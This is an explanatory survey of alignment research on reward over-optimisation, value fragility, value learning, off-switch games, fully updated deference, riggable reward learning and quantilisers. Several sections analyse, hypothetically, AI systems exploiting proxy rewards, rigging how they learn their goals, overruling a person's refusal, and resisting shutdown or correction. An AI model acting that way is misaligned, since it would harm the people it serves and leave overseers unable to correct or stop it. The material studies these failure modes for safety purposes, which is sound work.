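According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at first rises roughly with √K, where K measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. Beyond a certain K, the gold score falls, while the proxy score can keep rising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as a measure of how much the system is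 exploiting quirks of the proxy.

Later work found the same pattern with other training methods and model sizes, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that larger proxies lead to higher gold scores, and that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. In other experiments, more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable ones. Most comparisons in Canale's review cover only two to five model sizes, too few to predict what much larger systems will do.

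Aouad and colleagues measured how much additional training data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers. For each test question, they drew up to 8,192 answers from a language model and picked the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers a system chooses from, the harder it is optimising.

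They recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach at any number of answers. For the smallest proxy, this peak closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well. Either way, extra data helps less and less. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

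Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how hard to optimise, that K should grow in proportion to log M. Optimising less wastes some information in the data, and optimising more risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Imperfect proxies improved the answers in these experiments, so a target doesn't have to be exact to be useful. But the researchers could see the peak because they had the gold scores. Developers who rely on human raters have to estimate where the peak is, and the raters can share blind spots that no gold model has. Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work to test human preferences and to replace picking from a list with full training.

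### How much information a safe target needs

Picking a plan at random is usually harmless, because most random behaviour achieves very little. Pursuing a random target with great skill is much more dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare a robot with random movements, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary target. They ask how much a designer would have to tell the second robot about human preferences to keep it from doing worse than a safety threshold. Their answer is at least

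D / p

bits. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the robot might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is larger if arbitrary targets lead to worse results or if the safety threshold is higher.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on their scale, and an arbitrary target achieves about 0.01, including an allowance for variation. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot for a person to write, but little compared with the text language models learn from. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because they think specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes.

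Their theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Like the example of the robot that needed a separate rule for each of 2⁴⁰ situations, this assumption leaves out most of what makes human values learnable. For example, someone who knows that a woman wants her brother alive on Monday can be fairly sure she wants him alive on Tuesday.

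Marklund and colleagues then allow outcomes to fall into known groups, where every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that this wouldn't reduce the requirement much, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63 per cent, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. The amount of information a safe target needs therefore depends mostly on how well a learner can generalise, which the theorem doesn't settle. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a target with very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises weakly enough.

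### Whether value is fragile

Long before these results, Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. For example, a powerful system whose goal left out people's dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one pleasant experience, repeated for ever.

The researcher Katja Grace is not convinced that the specification has to be exact. She points out that the usual examples of failure involve someone writing down human values by hand and forgetting something important. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a system that had learned from photographs would include them. She expects learned values to be slightly wrong, as generated faces are, but not to leave out whole categories of things people care about.

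One reader replied that a maximiser would look for flaws in whatever model of morality it had learned. A program that generates typical faces doesn't do this, but one that searches for the image with the highest "face" score might find an image that looks nothing like a face. Wentworth objected that nobody has defined what "slightly wrong" means. Two descriptions of a good future may seem similar to a person but be far apart in a neural network's representation.

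Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks much of this disagreement arises because the question is incomplete. Fragility measures how sensitive the outcome is to errors, so the answer depends on which errors people have in mind and what happens afterwards. In the budget example, omitting b is harmless if the true value is a + b and disastrous if it is a × b. Even with a × b, people are four times better off if the robot stops once the spare resources run out. Two people who agree about how inaccurate the systems' values are may still disagree about fragility, because one expects a single maximiser to take over the world and calls value fragile, while the other expects many systems under continual correction and denies it.

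Grace's second argument is that if an AI doesn't take over suddenly, people can keep changing it, limiting what it does and building new systems. The outcome then depends on whether people correct its values faster than it gains influence. She notes that the world is already full of companies and political processes that aren't aligned with most people's values, and that laws and social pressure partly restrain them.

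The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a more general claim, that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised intensely for one will be worth little to the other. Exceptions are easy to find. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be satisfied with the future of someone who wants as many as possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may not mind a universe of lifeless objects. An agent that cares even a little about what others want may leave them much of what they value.

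Carlsmith also warns against relying on examples where an AI wants only paperclips, because its values are so different from human ones that even mild optimisation would lead to outcomes that diverge from what humans want. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty or helpfulness is a harder case. It would behave well in most ordinary situations, and he considers it an open question how intensely it would have to optimise before its choices became unacceptable.

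If values are fragile, so that slightly different values lead to very different ideal futures, a world optimised for human values may also be worth little by an AI's standards. Carlsmith thinks this matters most when taking over would be difficult or risky, because the AI would then have to weigh the risk against what it could expect if people stayed in charge. An AI that valued a human-run future less would have more reason to resist the corrections that Grace relies on.

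## Designs that do without a complete specification

Designers who can't write or learn the whole target can write a rule for finding it, keep the system uncertain about the target so that it lets people stop it, limit how hard the system searches, or have it learn from someone who knows which actions are safe. These designs depend on rejecting different steps of the sceptical argument, but all of them still require somebody to specify something correctly.

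### Writing a rule for finding the target

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts out not knowing its own utility function. It considers many candidates and weights each by the evidence for it. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h).

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a. The second sum runs over the candidate utility functions, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given h. Dewey accepts that nobody can write the target by hand, but he disputes step 4, assuming that evidence will reveal the target.

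Somebody still has to write P(U | h), the rule that links evidence to values. Dewey acknowledges this, claiming only that such an agent can learn any utility function if its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence. Suppose a woman tells her household robot that she is cutting down on sugar, then chooses cake over fruit three evenings running. The robot considers two utility functions, one that gives cake 1 and fruit 0, and one that does the reverse. A rule that gives more weight to her choices might assign the first function a probability of 0.9, so offering cake has an expected utility of 0.9 and offering fruit 0.1. A rule that gives more weight to her statements might assign it 0.2, so the robot should offer fruit, which then has an expected utility of 0.8. As with the tea drinker, watching her for longer can't show which rule is right.

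In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) raises a more basic doubt about how a system could learn a final value, meaning something it values for its own sake. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen, but only because keeping the queen usually helps it win, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. If a system revises what seemed to be its final goal because that goal fell short of some standard, then that standard was its real final goal all along. If it had no such standard, the change was arbitrary and the system hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

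One design gives the system a fixed final goal that it does not fully know. Nick Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. Learning about the writer changes the system's beliefs about the goal, but not the goal itself. Petersen accepts this as a kind of value learning and adds that people seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we can say that his final goal changed, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involves. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two descriptions. When a goal is too vague to act on, a reasoner can make it more specific by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. Petersen calls this standard "coherence", and compares meeting it to seating wedding guests so that as many as possible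 are near people they like.

Coherence needs some goals to start from, and Petersen would supply many simple ones and let the system blend them. His example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's choice between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if the weights are 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if they are 3, 3 and 4. People agonise over such choices because they think some weights would be better for them than others, and Petersen takes this as a sign that the simple goals together point to a more complex one.

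A coherent system can still have terrible goals. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. A system allowed to adjust its goals to fit the facts may also drop the ones that are hard to reach and settle for whatever is easiest. Petersen's answer to the regress therefore explains how a system could refine a goal, but whether the result is good depends on the simple goals and the method of blending them, and designers have to choose both.

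### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious rule of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The LessWrong Wiki article of the same name explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help him should give him box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

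Yudkowsky extends this to everyone alive and to much more than missing facts. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in the online alignment encyclopaedia Arbital, the system would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew and controlled themselves better. It would do this only to the extent that most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things. The target can therefore include values that someone has never shown or has not yet formed, so the proposal rejects step 4 for a much wider range of values than Dewey's rule does when its only evidence is what people have said and done.

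Fred is an easy case, because his wish for the diamond stays the same and he lacks only one fact. The man whose morality depends on his ancestors' ghosts is harder, because he may end up with different values depending on which arguments he hears first. Somebody has to specify how to extrapolate and how much agreement is enough, and nobody has done so in a form that a machine could use. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* expresses doubt that anyone could write the proposal down as a simple function of what a system observes. The proposal is also meant only for designers who are extremely confident that they can make a system pursue a complicated target, so it can't be the first thing anyone builds.

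### Why an uncertain system might let people stop it

A system could act while it is still uncertain about the target and let people correct it. In an assistance game, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what that is, and the robot learns about it from what the person does. This design conflicts with step 1, because a person who can stop the robot can protect things that its current estimate of the target leaves out.

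Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the simplest version in 2017 and called it the off-switch game. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) presents it with an example from Russell, in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Rob can book the hotel, do nothing, or propose it and let Alice decide.

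- Booking is worth 10, the average of −40 and 60.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Proposing the hotel is worth 18. There is a 60 per cent chance that Alice likes it, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and she refuses it otherwise.

Deferring is worth 8 more than booking because Alice's refusal prevents a loss that has a 40 per cent chance of happening and averages 20 when it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If U is the value of the action and the person approves it exactly when U is at least 0, then deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than either E[U] or 0, and it is more than both if U could be either positive or negative.

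The advantage shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. Such a small gain is easy to wipe out, and Neth points out that Rob may not learn Alice's true preference, for instance because the line is noisy. Suppose Rob mishears her answer with probability ε, in either direction. Obeying the answer Rob hears is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε,

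which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, Rob would calculate that the hotel is still worth about 2.8 to Alice even after hearing her say no, and would book it. The sum is the same if Rob hears perfectly but Alice gives the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time, so a system that knows people make mistakes has a reason to overrule them. In the first example, where Rob is less sure, deferring remains better until the error rate reaches about 31 per cent.

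Neth also questions whether an AI system would choose to learn. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could mislead. An agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will also refuse free information in some situations. Every real agent should give this some probability, because exact updating is NP-hard and machines break down. These points rule out a guarantee that the system will always defer, but they don't show that it would usually refuse. Where the gain from deferring is as large as 8 points out of 18, a small chance of faulty updating would rarely matter.

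Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only in very simple settings. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant called AssistanceZero for the video game *Minecraft*, where players build things out of blocks. The assistant isn't told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the player has in mind and must infer it from the player's actions. In a trial, it reduced the number of actions people needed to finish building. A system can therefore be useful even when its goal is very uncertain. But the designers of AssistanceZero knew what form the player's goal would take, and nobody knows this about human values in general.

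### What happens when the system has learned all it can

Deferring to a person is worthwhile for a system only while the person knows something the system doesn't. Arbital calls the resulting difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a system has narrowed its target down to two equally likely utility functions, and its programmers want to shut it down. To use invented numbers, a compromise between the two functions would score 40 out of 100, whichever is right. The programmers know which is right and would reach 70 on their own, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the system could reach 100 by avoiding the shutdown and watching people until it knows which function is right. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist the shutdown even before it knows.

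If the rule for learning the target is right, the result is worth 100 by people's own standards. But if the rule is slightly wrong, the system could end up certain of a target that people would reject. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) uses a caricature to describe the dispute over this between Russell's group at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI that is supposed to serve human preferences decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It would accept advice about the colour, but it would not treat a protest about the paperclips as evidence of a mistake, because its rule doesn't allow for the possibility that people don't want paperclips.

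Arbital argues that a system would eventually stop deferring to people even if some values are unlearnable and it can never become completely certain. Deference is useful only if people would act differently depending on which utility function is right, and in that case the system can learn which is right by watching them. If people would do the same thing either way, the system can do it too, probably better. Once no further evidence is available, the system will act on the probability-weighted average of the remaining candidates as if that average were a fixed target.

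Suppose a widow dies without leaving any sign of whether she wanted her old letters kept or burned. Her robot gives equal probability to two utility functions, A + B and A − B, where A covers everything it knows she cared about and B is the number of letters that survive. The average is

½(A + B) + ½(A − B) = A.

The robot's target no longer includes the letters, so it will burn them to light the stove if that helps A at all. A person in the same position would probably keep them, because burning can't be undone. This doesn't give the robot a reason to keep them, because keeping an option open is useful to it only if it might later find out which choice was right. An unlearnable value therefore recreates the problem of the incomplete target, and staying uncertain doesn't prevent this.

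A value that someone has not yet settled is different. If the man with the ghosts will decide next year what honesty means to him, his decision will be new information, so the system has a reason to wait for it. The system may also be able to affect what he decides.

### Learners that can choose their own evidence

A system that both learns and pursues a target can gain by learning one that is easy to satisfy. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A banker gets a reward of 10 and a doctor 1. If the child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

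Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as unriggable if, from any point on, the expression

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π the agent might follow. Here h is a complete history and e(h) is the average of the reward functions the agent might hold at the end of it, weighted by their probabilities. In other words, the agent can't shift the goal it expects to end up with. The child's learning process fails this test, because asking the mother leads to the banker's goal and asking the father leads to the doctor's.

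An agent with a riggable process can make choices that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point of reward. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet both a banker and a doctor would rather have asked the father and kept the extra point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, and that every riggable one would if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

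Unriggability doesn't rule out all manipulation. For example, suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. Normally it is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the rewarded side is equally likely to be white or black, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

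A stronger condition, called uninfluenceability, rules this out by requiring that the right reward function depend only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. If the child's parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either of them reveals what they both think. Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. An agent that must maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximise what people would have written if they had never switched it on.

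One experiment compared the two kinds of agent in a small grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 for each step. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. When both parents would say "doctor", it went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The ordinary agent avoided both parents, because without an answer its goal remained half "banker". It took the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure, but −0.1 by the correct one. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent went to ask the mother even though it already knew her answer, because its goal would become "banker" only once it heard her say so.

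The counterfactual agent did better partly because the experimenters defined the mother's answer as correct, so the design gives no protection if she is wrong. Outside a grid, the system would also have to work out what people would have written in a world that never existed, and they might have written nothing about, for example, a medicine that only the system could have invented.

The order in which a system learns matters too. *value learners and wireheading* notes that if its probabilities are well behaved, Dewey's agent can't deliberately raise the probability of one utility function, because it judges every plan by what the whole history would show. But a system that starts with one utility function and has rules for replacing it may develop in surprising ways. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents whose present values give them a reason to interfere with how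 they acquire new ones, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. Designers could make the child indifferent by adding 9 to the reward for becoming a doctor, so that both careers are worth 10. The child would then gain nothing by picking the parent, but would also have no reason to stop anyone else from tampering with the answer.

### Searching less hard

Limiting the search is another way to reject step 1. A system that doesn't push its score as high as possible may leave most of what the target omits unchanged. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one such design, the quantiliser. Designers start with a source of plans that are usually safe, such as those people would make themselves. The system scores these plans with its proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

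If a plan drawn from the source has a probability p of being disastrous, the quantiliser's choice has a probability of at most

p / q

of being disastrous. This is because the disastrous plans make up a share p of the source and the system chooses evenly from a share q, so even if every disastrous plan is in the top group, they fill only p/q of it. The bound holds however bad the proxy is.

In the earlier example, where a scoring fault affected one plan in a million, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent would choose a faulty plan at most once in 10,000 choices. True values in that example ran evenly from 0 to 10, so the plan it picks is usually worth about 9.95, close to the maximum. Choosing the best of n answers from a language model has a similar guarantee. If each answer has probability p of being disastrous, the chosen answer is disastrous with probability at most np, because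 this can happen only if at least one of the n answers is disastrous.

The proxy no longer has to be exact, but the designers must know that disasters are rare in their source of plans. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. If each choice really had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, 10,000 independent choices would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. More seriously, a quantiliser does only what its source might plausibly have produced. If the best 1 per cent of human plans for curing a disease all fail, so will the quantiliser's. Its designers could reduce q to one in a million to reach rarer and better plans, but if one plan in a million is disastrous, the bound on the chance of disaster rises to 1 and guarantees nothing.

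A bounded task limits a system through its goal rather than its search. A robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee has no use for a second, so it needn't take resources from anything else. Arbital lists such tasklike goals as one case where a system's target can differ from what people want without conflicting with it. Another case is a system that expects to lose more by fighting over a small difference than by accepting it.

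Such goals are harder to write than they look. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. If it estimates that its present plan has a 99 per cent chance of success, it can still raise its expected score by hiring guards for the cup. Telling it to stop at 99 per cent removes that incentive, but allows any plan that reaches 99 per cent, however destructive. The designers still need a way to favour ordinary plans, and a quantiliser is one candidate.

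### Leaving some options unranked

Where people don't rank every outcome, designers can reject step 5 by using a partial ranking, as Eckersley recommends. The system can then discard every option that is worse than another and let a person choose among the rest. Someone still has to find out which comparisons people make, and if people make only a few, the person will have too many options left to choose from.

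In 2025, the philosopher Elliott Thornley applied the idea of unranked options to the off switch. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. For example, a robot might prefer making five cups of coffee to three before a shutdown at noon, and twelve to nine before a shutdown in the evening, but not rank any noon result against any evening one. If blocking the off switch meant making one cup fewer whenever the shutdown came, the robot would leave the switch alone. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to be shut down at each time. Unlike Rob, it doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want, so it doesn't stop cooperating once it has fully learned what they want. However, the proof applies only to agents with exactly these preferences, and training might produce an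 agent with different ones.

### Learning from an adviser who knows what is safe

Step 2 assumes that either somebody must write the target down or the system must learn it. A system can avoid some disasters without either, if it has access to someone who knows how to avoid them. Kosoy's work on delegation, mentioned earlier for the bodyguard robot, formalises this idea. Her agent can act or let an adviser choose the next action. The adviser must never enter a trap, and must take the best action with at least a certain probability. The agent acts on its own only when it has enough evidence that the action is safe.

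For example, a robot might watch an adviser use a control panel with a hundred switches, some of which would start a fire. The adviser presses only safe switches, and on each turn has a 5 per cent chance of pressing the best one. After 59 turns, the robot has a 95 per cent chance of having seen the best switch pressed. If it can tell how well each switch worked, it can then press the best one every time and do much better than the adviser. Nobody has to explain what makes a switch dangerous, and the robot never finds out what most of the other switches do.

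Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent of this kind can have a regret bound even in a world with traps, which ordinary learners can't. Her proof covers problems with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The agent can recover from poor advice more easily than from dangerous advice. An adviser who presses the best switch only 1 per cent of the time makes learning about five times slower, but one who is wrong about which switches start fires can teach the robot to start one. People reliably know the traps in kitchens and power stations, but there may be no adviser who reliably knows the traps in plans that only a very capable system could think of.

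Advisers may also disagree about what counts as a trap. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without asking for whom, how closely and what must be given up. He thinks institutions will have to keep managing these questions because no technical design can settle them. He also thinks even a perfect objective would not be enough if people couldn't monitor what the system did. One of his examples is software that predicts crime from old arrest records. It most affects the residents of the neighbourhoods it sends police to, who have the least power to correct it. A police officer advising such a system might teach it to avoid missed burglaries above all, while a resident might teach it to avoid wrongful arrests.
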